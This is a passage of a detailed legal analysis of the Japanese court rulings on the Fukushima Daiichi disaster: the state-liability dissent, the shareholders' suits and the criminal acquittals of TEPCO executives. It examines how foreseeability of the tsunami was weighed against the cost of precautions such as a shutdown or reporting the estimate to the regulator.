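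In a concurring opinion printed in the Japanese text of the ruling, Koichi Kusano considered what would have happened if an earthquake of the predicted size had struck the unprotected plant. If it would also have caused a meltdown, he thought it might be fair to hold the state liable for the damage that earthquake would have done. But the 1896 earthquake had caused only moderate shaking on land, so a repeat would probably have left the outside power supply working. The water would have been shallow at reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 3 was drawing its power through reactor 2 that day because of repairs, but its batteries could have kept the cooling running for about 35 hours. Reactor 4 was not running. Kusano concluded that there was no proof that the smaller tsunami would have caused a similar accident.

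He admitted that relying on such accidents of timing was chilling, and even suggested that this could be a strong reason to find that the state had a duty to act. His opinion therefore helps the attorneys somewhat on duty, though he rejected the evacuees' claim on causation.

Courts hearing later evacuee cases, up to the latest ruling in 2026, have followed the majority and rejected claims against the state.

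### Justice Miura's dissent on foreseeability

Mamoru Miura, the dissenting justice, began with the legal test for giving an order. Under the technical standards, an operator had to take appropriate measures if its reactor facilities were "likely to be damaged by a tsunami". The English word "likely" suggests a higher probability than the original Japanese word, *osore*, which means a risk or fear that something may happen.

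Miura interpreted this test in light of the law's purpose of preventing even extremely rare disasters. The minister had to use the latest scientific knowledge and err on the side of safety where it was uncertain. Neither the company's finances nor electricity users' interests could excuse a failure to take necessary measures. The minister therefore had to consider more than the tsunamis that experts could confidently predict "based on established views".

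He then concluded that the 2002 assessment was a reasonable basis for that judgment, largely because of how the experts had produced it. They had used past earthquake models and research on the plate boundary, discussed the opposing views, and explained their conclusions. In his view, the approval of many experts after such a discussion made the assessment more reliable, and the geological objections did not rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

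He held this view despite gaps in the evidence. The earthquake records were short and scientists did not fully understand how tsunami earthquakes happen, but he thought it natural that "prediction of such natural phenomena is difficult and involves uncertainties". He attributed the C grades to the small number of past earthquakes. The committee had given those grades on the understanding that a similar earthquake would happen somewhere in the zone, so he did not treat them as a reason to doubt the assessment.

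Miura was more critical of the civil engineers' method. JSCE's subcommittee included researchers from TEPCO and other power companies, and its main task was to standardise how engineers calculate tsunami heights. He saw no sign that it had treated the division of the sea floor into earthquake zones as a major issue. He thought that by drawing small zones around past tsunamis, it had overlooked that a tsunami could occur where none had before. This is a good reason not to treat the two publications of 2002 as equal and opposite expert opinions, since the committee had studied where earthquakes could happen and the engineers had mainly studied the resulting tsunamis.

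Miura concluded that the minister could have recognised the danger by about July 2003, a year after the assessment appeared. If the regulator had calculated the tsunami or told TEPCO to do so, the result would have been similar to that of 2008. Water at that height would plainly threaten the emergency power equipment, which stood on the ground floor or in the basement. Instead, TEPCO told the regulator in August 2002 that tsunami earthquakes happen only in particular places and that none had ever been recorded off Fukushima. The regulator told TEPCO to find out why the committee thought otherwise. TEPCO consulted one member, who said he had objected but his colleagues had decided such earthquakes could happen anywhere. The regulator then let TEPCO leave the matter to research on probabilities, in Miura's view without properly checking the company's explanation.

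He also disagreed with the majority about causation. A wall would take years to build, so TEPCO would have needed to make the emergency power equipment watertight in the meantime. The 2008 calculation showed water nearly 5 m deep around one building that housed some of this equipment. Doors and openings designed for that depth, with a safety margin, could have kept out much of the water that came in 2011.

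Miura's reasoning is the most careful defence of the assessment, because he did not need to presume that it was correct. He asked only whether a regulator with a duty to prevent rare disasters could reasonably disregard it. But the answer depends heavily on the statute. The minister can make an order under the Electricity Business Act to protect the public before anyone is hurt, and can leave the operator to choose the measures. The criminal courts had to decide whether individuals were guilty of causing deaths by failing to take a particular precaution, and a risk great enough to justify an order may not be enough to support a conviction.

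### The shareholders' case

On 13 July 2022, less than four weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, the Tokyo District Court applied similar reasoning to TEPCO's former executives. Shareholders had sued on the company's behalf to make its former directors pay for losses from the accident. The court ordered Katsumata, Takekuro, Muto and Masataka Shimizu, TEPCO's president at the time of the accident, to pay the company about 13 trillion yen.

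The court found that the 2002 assessment had "considerable scientific reliability". It held that directors of a nuclear company had to respond in some way to a danger identified by such an assessment. Muto was entitled to ask JSCE for its opinion, but he and the others should have made sure the plant had some protection while they waited. The judges thought TEPCO could have made the main buildings and the rooms containing vital equipment watertight in time.

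The Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling in June 2025, but the district court's approach avoids a weakness in the criminal prosecution. The directors could have acted on the assessment before JSCE had finished, without accepting it completely. Evidence too uncertain to justify closing the plant could still have justified installing watertight doors.

### What a presumption would demand of operators

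The attorneys' presumption would have required more of an operator. An official assessment would stand unless special circumstances cast doubt on it, so an operator would need evidence against it to set it aside. For the 2002 assessment, that meant evidence that a tsunami earthquake could not happen off Fukushima. The committee had included Fukushima largely because nobody had such evidence. The less scientists knew about an area, the harder it would be for an operator to overcome the presumption.

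It is also unclear what the court would be presuming. The C grades came from the same committee as the assessment and were just as much the state's view. Anyone who defers to the committee should accept both its conclusion that the earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone and its slightly low confidence in that conclusion. Together, these support planning for the earthquake as a possibility, but not treating it as an established danger.

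Even an operator that fully accepted the assessment would not have known from it whether to shut down. At the committee's rate of one tsunami earthquake in about 530 years for a single stretch of the trench, the chance of one off Fukushima during the four years that TEPCO needed to build a breakwater would have been:

1 − exp(−4/530) ≈ 0.0075, or about 0.75%.

If every such earthquake caused core damage, the rate of core damage would be about 19 times the goal of once in 10,000 years, and the case for a shutdown would be very strong. But the 15.7 m estimate was a worst case, and the frequencies Muto's staff had shown him for reactor 6 were much lower. If a tsunami above 10 m came once in 10,000 to 100,000 years and caused both core damage and containment failure, that frequency would meet the goal for core damage but miss the goal for containment failure.

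The presumption would also have applied well beyond Fukushima Daiichi. The zone ran past other nuclear plants, such as Onagawa and Tokai No. 2, and the committee was publishing assessments for other seas around Japan. If each assessment created a duty to keep every plant that might flood closed until its operator had finished new defences, a few lines of cautious reasoning about a poorly understood fault could have led to the shutdown of much of a region's electricity supply.

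A more modest rule would be easier to defend. An official warning with a low confidence grade could oblige an operator to calculate promptly what the event would do to its plant, then take precautions in proportion to the danger, taking their cost into account. Under that rule, TEPCO should have commissioned the calculation in 2002 instead of 2008, and would have had several more years to consider watertight doors or better-placed emergency power. But this would not have been enough to convict the executives, because the prosecution would still have had to prove that those measures would have prevented the deaths. That is why the attorneys had argued that the plant should have been shut down.

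A strong presumption could also make official warnings less useful. Scientists and officials would have a reason to weaken or delay their warnings if they knew that any published possibility might close a power station. If the attorneys were right about why the Cabinet Office wanted a caution on the assessment's first page, such pressure existed even without a presumption.

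## The criminal courts' view that the assessment was not enough

The three criminal courts acquitted the executives because they thought the 2002 assessment had too little evidence behind it to oblige the executives to shut down the plant. As the designated attorneys had argued the case, a shutdown was the only precaution that would have prevented the accident. None of the courts held that the assessment was wrong, or that nobody could have imagined a tsunami above the 10-metre ground.

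### The District Court's test

According to the summary in the Tokyo High Court's (東京高等裁判所) review of the 2019 ruling, the Tokyo District Court began with the precaution and asked how reliable and concrete the grounds for expecting a tsunami had to be before the law could require that precaution under threat of punishment. A more burdensome precaution needed better grounds.

The attorneys said that TEPCO should have kept the water off the site, out of the buildings and out of the rooms with vital equipment, and should have placed spare pumping and cooling equipment on high ground. It should also have kept the reactors shut down until this work was finished. But they did not claim that TEPCO could have finished in time if it had started when the executives learned of the danger. The judges therefore considered only whether the executives had to stop the reactors by early March 2011.

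The judges accepted that a nuclear accident can cause enormous harm. But scientists still cannot predict tsunamis accurately, and the judges reasoned that a duty to prepare for every possible tsunami would make it impossible to run a nuclear plant, even though the law allowed plants to operate. A voluntary shutdown would also have been hard to arrange. No accident had happened and no regulator had ordered a shutdown, so TEPCO would have needed concrete reasons to persuade its own staff, local governments, government agencies and the neighbouring utility, Tohoku Electric.

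The judges used nuclear regulations and official guidelines to decide how much safety society expected. They concluded that operators had to protect their plants against natural disasters they could reasonably predict from the latest science, but did not have to guarantee that radioactive material would never escape. The executives could therefore be guilty only if the knowledge available at the time was reliable and concrete enough to make a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground level reasonably predictable.

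The judges thought the three executives had some ability to foresee such a tsunami, since all three knew at least that some people thought one possible. But Muto and Takekuro had heard that the assessment was unreliable and that specialists were still studying it. Nobody inside or outside TEPCO had told any of the three to close the plant. The judges added that further enquiries would not have turned up better evidence, because none existed.

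This makes foreseeability a matter of degree, so the same warning might require a cheap precaution but not a costly one. The approach is sensible, but the judges applied it only to a shutdown and never decided what the warning required of TEPCO short of a shutdown. Their reliance on regulation is more troubling, because if a regulator requires too little of operators, the criminal law will too. The High Court defended this reliance by reasoning that Japan secures nuclear safety mainly through legislation and official supervision, so the regulator's conduct and other operators' practice are important evidence of the level of safety required.

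### Why the High Court gave the assessment weight but still acquitted

When the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023, it asked whether the 2002 assessment was the kind of information that would make the people running the plant aware of a realistic possibility of a tsunami above the plant's 10-metre ground level. The trial judges had made the burden of a shutdown part of their test of the evidence, but the appeal judges considered the shutdown only after examining the information and then what each executive knew.

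The court wrote that the assessment carried too much weight for operators to overlook, because many specialists in the relevant fields had discussed and agreed on it in a government body. It thought operators should have used their technical staff and contacts among seismologists to examine the assessment carefully. But an operator can have a duty to examine a warning without having a duty to accept it. TEPCO had asked experts about the assessment, commissioned calculations and surveyed the coast for old tsunami deposits, and the court did not think the executives had to order more research.

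After its own examination, the court found that the committee had not clearly explained why it treated the whole trench as one zone, that the committee had little confidence in its conclusion, and that scientists and public bodies had not generally accepted that conclusion. The court therefore considered that the assessment deserved attention but did not convey a realistic possibility.

The court had a separate objection to the 15.7 m estimate. TEPCO's subsidiary had assumed that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima, which was the most doubtful point. It had then varied the details and picked the worst result, as the civil engineers' method required. The court said that this amplified a kind of uncertainty that the method was not designed to handle. The engineers and the committee had published their views less than six months apart and shared some of the same experts, but they had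 divided the sea floor in completely different ways. The court thought that even well-informed operators could not be expected to combine the two views.

The objection is easier to assess if one separates the quantities involved:

yearly chance of flooding = chance that the earthquake source exists × yearly rate of earthquakes there if it does × chance that such an earthquake floods the site

The 15.7 m estimate was relevant only to the last of these, while the court doubted whether the source existed. The court was right that a large calculated wave does not make the earthquake any more likely. However, doubt about the source reduces the chance of flooding without making it zero, so the estimate could still have been useful for planning even though it was not a forecast.

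TEPCO's 2004 trial analysis had tried to include all these quantities. The court called the technique inadequate, but still counted the low result as a reason the executives had no cause to expect a tsunami above 10 m. That result should not have provided much reassurance if the technique was too poor to establish a danger.

The judges then considered whether other evidence could make up for the weakness of the assessment. The 13.552 m estimate, based on the 1677 earthquake, had the same weakness as the 15.7 m one, and also a technical problem. The subsidiary wanted to match Ibaraki Prefecture's model of that earthquake, in which some parts of the fault slip more than others. The civil engineers' method made it hard to vary the details of such a model, so the subsidiary used a similar one instead. The court thought the result therefore hardly reflected the features of the original model.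 Researchers were also quickly learning more about the great Jogan earthquake of 869 by studying the sand its tsunami had left behind. But TEPCO's November 2008 calculation for a repeat of that earthquake gave only about 9 m.

The court also rejected the argument that the executives had a duty to gather more information. In its view, such a duty would have required TEPCO to find support for the assessment that the assessment itself did not offer, and to work out how to apply it before JSCE had done so.

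The court said that closing a nuclear plant is a drastic step that requires a fairly high degree of foreseeability. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply electricity, and it had to consider whether an unreliable supply might itself endanger lives or harm the economy. It could not close the plant for vague reasons. The seismic recheck did not change this, because it was a voluntary review that left the plant's existing permits in force.

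### Why the other works did not help the prosecution

The attorneys had at times suggested that the sea wall and other works would have prevented the accident by themselves. The High Court thought this relied on hindsight. The main expert evidence was a witness's statement that it was not physically impossible.

A wall designed from the 2008 calculation would have been 17.5 to 22 m above the construction datum on the southern side of the site, with no wall in front of reactors 1 to 4. TEPCO's engineers later reconstructed the real tsunami and found that keeping it out would also have required a wall in front of the reactors and a wall about 24 m high along part of the southern side. Watertight doors would probably have failed too, because the water at the main points of the turbine buildings in the reconstruction was 4 to 5 m deep or more even with the planned wall in place, compared with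 about 1 m in the 2008 simulation.

The court then objected that the attorneys wanted TEPCO to close the plant until it had finished works that would not have prevented the accident. This is a fair criticism of the attorneys' reasoning, because they had justified the shutdown by the need for the works. It is weaker as an account of what would have happened. TEPCO's staff had told Muto that a breakwater could not be ready before the middle of 2012. If TEPCO had closed the plant in 2008 to wait for it, the reactors would have been idle on 11 March 2011, even if the breakwater later proved inadequate.

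### Whether reliability is a legal or a scientific question

The attorneys had argued that judges should assess the reliability of a scientific warning purely by scientific standards. The High Court replied that it was deciding whether the committee's conclusion had enough reasoning and data behind it for the law to require executives to foresee the harm, and to punish them if they did not. It was not deciding whether the committee's experts deserved trust. The committee had said that it could not rule out an earthquake off Fukushima, and science alone could not determine whether that statement was a sufficient basis for criminal liability.

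The court was right to separate these questions. Seismologists can say whether an earthquake is possible, how often it might happen and how good the evidence is, but not how much evidence the state should need before it punishes someone for failing to act. That depends on the purpose of punishment and the cost of the precaution.

In December 2008, TEPCO received advice to find positive evidence before setting the assessment aside. An operator might sensibly follow that advice, but the High Court said a criminal court could not adopt it as a rule without reversing the burden of proof.

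Maeda, the criminal-law scholar who wrote notes on the rulings, supports the acquittals for a related reason: he has long objected to the sense-of-unease theory. If he is right that the prosecution relied on that theory, a committee's statement that it cannot rule out a danger expresses only unease, even though it comes from experts, and judges still need a legal standard for when ignoring it is a crime.

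The best argument against the High Court's standard is Justice Miura's view, in his 2022 dissent on the state's liability, that regulators should resolve scientific uncertainty in favour of safety. If he is right, the words "cannot rule out" are a reason to act, and it makes little sense to discount a warning because it openly acknowledged that its data were limited. Miura drew his legal standard from the purpose of nuclear safety law, not from science alone, whereas the High Court drew its standard from the requirements of criminal guilt.

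His argument exposes a weakness in the High Court's reasoning, though it does not show that the executives were criminals. Once the court had said that the sufficiency of a warning was a legal question, it needed to explain how strong the science had to be. It did not say what probability would amount to a realistic possibility, or how many experts would have to agree. Executives who receive a disputed warning therefore cannot tell from the judgment how much stronger this one would have had to be.

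### The Supreme Court's three grounds

Three justices of the Supreme Court (最高裁判所) unanimously dismissed the attorneys' final appeal on 5 March 2025. The attorneys had alleged only ordinary errors of law and fact, which are not grounds for a final appeal under the Code of Criminal Procedure. The justices nevertheless considered foreseeability on their own authority.

They gave three reasons for accepting the High Court's view of the 2002 assessment:

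1. The committee had not offered positive support, of a kind likely to win general acceptance, for its claim that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone.
2. The Earthquake Headquarters had itself given the claim a low confidence rating.
3. There was evidence that nuclear safety agencies, local governments responsible for disaster planning and others had not fully adopted the assessment, and the justices saw no reason to doubt that evidence.

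For these reasons, the justices found it hard to call the High Court's conclusion unreasonable. They agreed that the assessment was not the kind of information that would have made the executives aware of a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than the 10-metre ground, and that the executives had not in fact been aware of such a possibility.

The justices probably did not mean to require actual awareness, although they wrote that the charge presupposed that the executives had been aware of a realistic possibility. Negligence normally requires only that the accused could have foreseen the harm, so people who carelessly fail to notice a danger can still be guilty. The justices also considered what the information should have made the executives realise, and they stated their conclusion in terms of foreseeability.

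In their joint decision, the justices were also less clear than the lower courts about how the evidence required depends on the precaution. They described the charge as a failure to take protective measures and treated a realistic possibility as its premise, but concluded that the executives had no duty to shut down the plant. Only Justice Kusano's separate opinion expressly tied the required degree of foreseeability to the shutdown. A later court could read the joint decision as requiring a realistic possibility before any precaution becomes compulsory, or only before a drastic one does.

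### What the 2025 decision binds

The decision made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final. It has limited weight as precedent because the justices reviewed only one of the High Court's findings of fact, and asked whether it conflicted with logic or ordinary experience, not whether they would have made it themselves. The High Court had reviewed the trial judges' account of events with the same deference. The decision therefore shows that judges could reasonably find the tsunami unforeseeable on this evidence, not that they had to.

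The justices also did not set a general rule on scientific warnings. They did not hold that an official warning can never make a disaster foreseeable, or that a low confidence rating always prevents a warning from doing so. They considered the three grounds together and did not say whether any one would have been enough. A warning with better evidence, a higher confidence rating or wider official use could therefore lead to a different result without contradicting the decision.

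The decision will still have some influence, because the justices approved the High Court's legal evaluation as well as its view of the facts. Executives accused of failing to close a dangerous facility can cite it for the principle that a duty to close requires more than a theoretical danger. Their lawyers will probably also go through the three grounds. But judges should treat these grounds as relevant considerations, not as conditions that every warning has to meet.

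### The shareholders' case on appeal

On 6 June 2025, three months after the Supreme Court's decision, civil judges of the Tokyo High Court ruled on the shareholders' claim against TEPCO's former directors. The Courts of Japan have published the judgment. In 2022 the District Court had ordered four of the directors to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen, made up of:

- 1.615 trillion yen for decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water
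- 7.083 trillion yen for compensation to victims
- 4.623 trillion yen for decontamination and the interim storage of waste.

The High Court cancelled the whole order and dismissed the shareholders' own appeal, in which they had asked for 23.4 trillion yen.

The judges did not require the shareholders to show that the directors could have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one. It was enough that the directors could have foreseen one even slightly higher than the 10-metre ground, because the plant had no protection against water there and about 1 m of it could have cut off all power.

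They were much stricter about how concrete the danger had to be. Their reasoning went as follows:

1. Directors have a duty to order prompt defences only if the danger is concrete enough to require them.
2. If the danger is that concrete, the tsunami could come at any time, including while the company is building the defences.
3. A nuclear accident would be so harmful that the company could not accept this risk, unless science showed that no tsunami would come before the work was finished. No such science existed.
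4. The directors would therefore have to shut down the plant, not just order the work.
5. They would need grounds reliable enough to justify a shutdown to the many people it affected, including those most concerned about its effects on daily life and business.

The 2008 calculation also showed water on the main site of TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Fukushima Daini, so the judges thought TEPCO would have had to close both plants. Together they generated the equivalent of about 23% of yearly demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.9 to 11.2 yen for the fuel thermal power stations would have burned instead, so the judges thought electricity prices would eventually have had to rise.

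The assessment failed this test for much the same reasons as in the criminal case. The judges agreed that leading seismologists had produced it and that operators should respect it. But they found that the committee had settled some disagreements to warn the public, and not on purely scientific grounds. They also noted that nobody involved had felt any urgency. Even the TEPCO engineers who favoured including the assessment in the seismic recheck did so because they expected the reviewers to insist on it. The judges concluded that Muto had not acted unreasonably in consulting JSCE before committing TEPCO to defences.

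The civil judges were more careful than the criminal court with two pieces of evidence. They said that TEPCO could not directly compare the estimated frequency of a tsunami with the safety goals for core damage, because engineers would first have to work out how the buildings and equipment would respond. They also acknowledged that the calculated tsunami height of about 9 m for the Jogan earthquake would probably have risen by 20 to 30% if TEPCO had varied the details of the fault, to roughly 10.8 to 11.7 m, which is above the level of the site. But scientists were still revising the model of that earthquake, and the judges found no evidence that the directors knew or could have known of the likely increase.

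The judges' test is weak where it moves from works to a shutdown, because it leaves directors with no duty to act until the evidence is strong enough to justify closing the plant. A company can take a modest precaution against a danger it considers unlikely, as the operator of the Tokai No. 2 plant did when it added some flood protection without closing the plant. The District Court reasoned this way when it said that TEPCO should have made vital rooms watertight while it waited for JSCE. The High Court answered that nobody at the time would have relied on watertight doors alone against water 3 to 5 m above the site. That is a good reason to doubt that TEPCO would have chosen the doors or that they would have worked, but it does not justify requiring stronger evidence before directors have to consider any protection.

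Oddly, the test also made a duty harder to establish when the possible harm was more severe. The judges required a shutdown because a nuclear accident would be terrible, and they required strong evidence because a shutdown would be disruptive. By contrast, the Tokushima District Court held in the milk-poisoning case of 1973 that people must take more precautions against a vague danger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

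The judges seem to have been uneasy about their own standard. They would not extend the no-fault liability of nuclear operators to directors, but they said the directors bore a heavy social responsibility. They added that, after the accident, courts should move towards accepting less concrete foreseeability and imposing a stricter duty on nuclear directors. This remark did not affect the result, but it makes the ruling less useful as a guide to later cases.

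The ruling also lacks the authority of a Supreme Court decision. Shareholders who lose in a High Court can seek a further appeal, and only the Supreme Court could make this test authoritative for directors generally.

### Whether the standard of proof explains the different outcomes

A criminal court must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court can act on a high degree of probability. The stricter standard mattered in the criminal case, where the High Court repeatedly said that doubt remained. But it may not fully explain why the criminal courts acquitted the executives when the Tokyo District Court had ordered them to pay damages in the civil case.

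But the criminal standard of proof cannot be the whole explanation, because the civil judges in 2025 also found the tsunami unforeseeable, and they did not have to resolve reasonable doubts in the directors' favour. The two civil courts in the shareholders' case applied the same standard of proof to largely the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions.

The precaution that each court had in mind fits the outcomes better:

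| Ruling | Type of case | Precaution considered | Tsunami foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, 2020 | Civil, against the state | An order to protect the plant | Yes |
| Tokyo District Court, 2022 | Civil, against directors | Watertight buildings and rooms | Yes |
| Tokyo High Court, 2025 | Civil, against directors | Shutdown | No |
| Three criminal rulings, 2019 to 2025 | Criminal | Shutdown | No |

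The pattern covers only a few cases, and the judges also disagreed about the quality of the assessment. The District Court in the shareholders' case found that it had considerable scientific reliability, while the High Court stressed how little positive support the committee had given. But these disagreements are partly about what the evidence had to justify. A short explanation and a low confidence grade seriously weaken an argument for closing two power stations. They matter much less when deciding whether to fit watertight doors, and less still when deciding whether to tell the regulator about a calculation.

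## The view that the warning should at least have been reported

Justice Koichi Kusano, in a supplementary opinion to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, took the view that the 15.7 m estimate was too weak to require TEPCO to close its nuclear plant but strong enough to require it to tell its regulator. He agreed with the acquittals on the charge as the designated attorneys had framed it, but thought the attorneys might have built a case on TEPCO's failure to report the figure promptly. His argument depends on the principle that the foreseeability a court requires varies with the precaution it is asked to impose.

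### The JR West principle

The principle comes from the Supreme Court's 2017 decision in the trial of three successive presidents of JR West over a derailment. In 1996 the company rebuilt the curve where the train later derailed, reducing its radius from 600 m to 304 m and its speed limit from 95 to 70 km/h. The limit on the straight track before it was 120 km/h. In 2005 a driver entered the curve at about 115 km/h, fast enough to overturn the train. The prosecution argued that the presidents should have ordered automatic braking equipment for that curve.

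The court upheld their acquittals because nothing had identified this curve as especially dangerous. JR West had more than 2,000 other curves at least as tight, and only 13 of 113 private railways had installed such equipment on any curve. JR West was already installing it on this line when the accident happened and brought it into use two months later.

Justice Onuki wrote in a supplementary opinion that the degree of foreseeability needed for negligence depends on the duty in question and the facts of the case. If it were enough to know that drivers sometimes fail to brake, JR West would have had to equip a great many curves at once, under threat of punishment, although no law required the equipment on any of them.

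The prosecution had relied on earlier rulings about large fires to argue that a general awareness of danger was enough. Onuki distinguished those rulings because the law already required fire precautions, on the assumption that fires happen, and the people responsible knew that their own precautions were deficient. Someone who neglects an existing legal duty can therefore be guilty on a more general awareness of danger. The case against the TEPCO executives would likewise have been easier if the company had already had a duty to report.

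Maeda attributes the principle to the 2017 decision as a whole and calls it obvious, though only Onuki stated it explicitly. He describes it as weighing the value of the activity, the seriousness of the possible harm, how foreseeable the harm was, and how much precaution the public expects.

The judges at the TEPCO trial used almost the same words as Onuki when they asked for evidence strong enough to justify closing the plant, the only precaution that the attorneys claimed TEPCO could have taken in time. Kusano was more specific. He reasoned that closing the plant would have seriously affected national energy policy and daily life, so the tsunami had to be probable enough for the executives to justify their decision to everyone with a stake in TEPCO. He did not think the evidence showed that it was.

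The same principle should make a light precaution easier to require. Sending a calculation to the regulator takes little time or money and does not require shutting down a reactor.

### Justice Kusano's argument

Kusano began with the minister's power to order an operator to protect its plant. In his view, this power meant that protective works could start even if TEPCO's executives did not order them. But the minister could act only on information the government had. The executives' most urgent responsibility was therefore to report important safety information promptly.

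He derived a duty to report the 2008 calculation from three facts:

- The 2002 assessment carried too much weight to overlook, even though experts did not fully agree with it.
- The regulator had asked TEPCO to report the results of the seismic recheck.
- A tsunami of 15.7 m could have had a severe effect on the site.

TEPCO did not report the estimate to the government until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster and more than two years and ten months after receiving it.

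Kusano then considered what a prompt report might have changed:

1. The minister would have ordered TEPCO without delay to protect the plant against the calculated tsunami.
2. Each reactor had to stop for a government inspection at intervals of no more than 13 months.
3. The inspectors had to confirm that the equipment met the technical standards, so they could not have finished until TEPCO had completed the works.
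4. All the reactors on the 10-metre ground would therefore have stopped within 13 months of the order.
5. TEPCO could not have completed the works by March 2011, so the reactors would still have been idle when the tsunami came, and the deaths and injuries might not have happened.

The minister would have had to give the order by about 11 February 2010 for the inspection cycle to stop every reactor in time. That left about 22 months from April 2008 for TEPCO to report and the minister to decide.

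Under this argument, no executive had to decide whether the assessment was right. The argument also involves a different view of the 15.7 m figure from the Tokyo High Court's. The court had said that operators could not be expected to combine the assessment with the civil engineers' method, but Kusano described the figure as the result of correctly applying that method to the assessment. The two positions are partly compatible, because a regulator can need to see a calculation even if it is a poor forecast.

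Kusano's account also weakens one of the reasons for the acquittals. The lower courts counted in the executives' favour that no public authority had urged TEPCO to close the plant. But for almost the whole period, TEPCO had not given the regulator the 15.7 m figure, so the regulator's silence is poor evidence of how it would have reacted to that figure.

TEPCO may not have had a duty to report the figure. The High Court had described the seismic recheck as a voluntary exercise outside the legal regulation of reactors, and TEPCO had not yet submitted its final report. The company could argue that it owed the regulator only a finished evaluation, not every trial calculation. Kusano cited no provision that expressly required an operator to report an interim result at once, so the argument for a duty is weaker here than in the fire cases that Onuki discussed. However, Muto had decided that the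 final report would use the existing method, without the assessment's earthquake, so the regulator might not have received the figure even then.

### Whether the regulator would have acted

Kusano acknowledged that the first step, a prompt order, needed careful examination. There is evidence on both sides. According to the High Court, the official examining the recheck did not think it should include the assessment. The regulator also raised no objection when it learned that TEPCO would base its final report on the existing method.

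But the regulator had been concerned about tsunamis larger than the plants were designed for. In October 2006 it told all the operators to consider what they would do if such a tsunami disabled their emergency seawater pumps. TEPCO replied in April 2007 that it was looking into making the pump motors watertight. Three months later, the company moved its staff to work on earthquake resistance because of the earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and the project made little further progress. A regulator that had already asked about such a tsunami might well have taken a 15.7 m estimate seriously.

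Kusano's own reasoning has a further difficulty. If an order to build defences would have closed the reactors within 13 months, a minister who understood this would have had to weigh the same disputed assessment against the same loss of electricity. Reporting the warning would have moved the hard decision from the executives to the minister without improving the evidence.

Reporting the warning to the minister would still have been worthwhile. The minister had legal authority to impose the cost, could consult experts who did not work for TEPCO, and did not have to be convinced that anyone had committed a crime. On Justice Miura's reading of the technical standards, a risk of damage was enough for an order. Kusano linked whether the minister would have given an order to whether he should have, presumably because a court may be reluctant to assume that a minister would have neglected a legal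 duty.

Kusano's argument is also in tension with the 2022 judgment on the state's liability, in which he joined the majority. The majority concluded that an order would probably not have prevented the accident, because TEPCO would have built a sea wall that would not have stopped the 2011 tsunami. In 2025 Kusano suggested that an order might have prevented it, because the reactors would have been shut down.

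Both conclusions can be right if they assume different dates for the order. Suppose the defences took four years, the minimum that TEPCO's staff gave Muto for a breakwater. After an order in 2003, TEPCO would have finished them by about 2007 and would have been running its reactors behind them in 2011. After an order in early 2009, the defences would still have been unfinished in 2011 and the reactors idle. The Sendai High Court had held that the minister should have acted by the end of 2006, in which case the outcome could have depended on a few months of building work.

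The 2022 majority did not analyze this possibility. Justice Kanno came closest, writing that while a wall was unfinished, the parties would have considered a temporary shutdown or faster construction. If Kusano's account of the inspections is correct, the majority should have asked whether the plant would have been running.

### Whether anyone could prove that a report would have prevented the deaths

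Shutting down the reactors matters to the argument because defences built to the warning might have failed. Walls designed from the 2008 calculation would have guarded mainly the southern side, but the wave that flooded the site came over the breakwater from the east. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured six of the committee's zones together, and Kanno noted that the fault slipped about five times as far as in 1896. The High Court added the legal objection that nobody can have a duty to prevent a danger greater than the one they could foresee. A shutdown would have helped whichever way the water came, so the mismatch between the predicted and actual tsunami weakens Kusano's argument much less than it weakens any argument for walls or doors.

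Stopping a reactor does not make it completely safe, because the fuel keeps producing heat. The trial judges observed that, by the attorneys' own account, TEPCO would also have had to keep the reactor vessels full of water to be certain of avoiding the accident. They thought this measure was based on what engineers learned after the disaster and would have been technically difficult before it.

Reactor 4 gives some reason to think that a long shutdown would have been enough. It was shut down for inspection on 11 March 2011, and all its fuel was in a storage pool. Kusano recorded in 2022 that nobody added water to the pool for more than eight days after the power failed, yet the fuel stayed covered. If the other reactors had been shut down for months, their operators would probably have had much more time to restore cooling. Even so, Kusano said only that the deaths and injuries might have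 been avoided.

A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the minister would have given an order, that it would have come early enough, that it would have kept the reactors closed, and that closure would have prevented the explosions. If each step were 90% likely once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would be only about 66% likely, which leaves ample room for reasonable doubt.

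The involvement of other people does not rule out conviction, as the case of the health ministry official and the hazardous drug products shows. But proving what a minister would have done about a disputed earthquake warning would be harder than proving what officials and companies would have done about a dangerous product already on sale.

A charge of failing to report the warning would also not have applied equally well to all three executives. Kusano described the duty as TEPCO's, but only individuals can be guilty under Article 211. Muto knew the 15.7 m figure early enough for a report to have made a difference. Takekuro learned it only nine or ten months before the last date on which an order would certainly have stopped every reactor in time, and the courts found no evidence that Katsumata knew of it.

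### Why the court could not convict on the failure to report

In a Japanese criminal trial, the prosecution sets out in a count (*soin*) the specific facts it intends to prove, and the court decides whether it has proved them. The prosecution had charged the executives with keeping the plant running without protective measures. They had not had to answer a claim that they should have sent a calculation to the regulator by a certain date, and the trial judges had not examined what the minister would then have done.

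Kusano therefore accepted that the lower courts were right not to try the reporting failure. He thought it was closely enough related to the charge that the attorneys could have amended the count, as they had already done once. But he did not think the law required the judges to order or encourage an amendment.

Maeda gives the opinion little weight. He points out that Kusano supported the acquittals and reads him as saying that no amendment had been necessary. Kusano claimed only that the judges had not broken the law by failing to prompt one. But Maeda is right that the opinion could not affect the criminal case, which was over. The opinion is one justice's view of a charge that nobody had brought, and it rests on facts that neither side had reason to contest.

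Kusano discussed whether a report might have prevented the deaths, but not how foreseeable they had to be for the failure to report to count as negligence. The JR West principle suggests a lower threshold, since reporting is a light burden. The danger was also quite specific, because the 2008 calculation showed where the water would come from and how deep it would be, and the regulator's study group had discussed how such flooding could cut off the power. The executives lacked good evidence that the earthquake would happen, but that is different from having only the vague unease that the Sapporo High Court had rejected as a basis for guilt.

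### The duty to gather more information

The attorneys had proposed a more demanding duty, under which the executives had to follow JSCE's study and seek information about it. The trial judges replied that executives of such a large and specialised company could normally rely on what the responsible department told them, and that further enquiries would have produced no better information.

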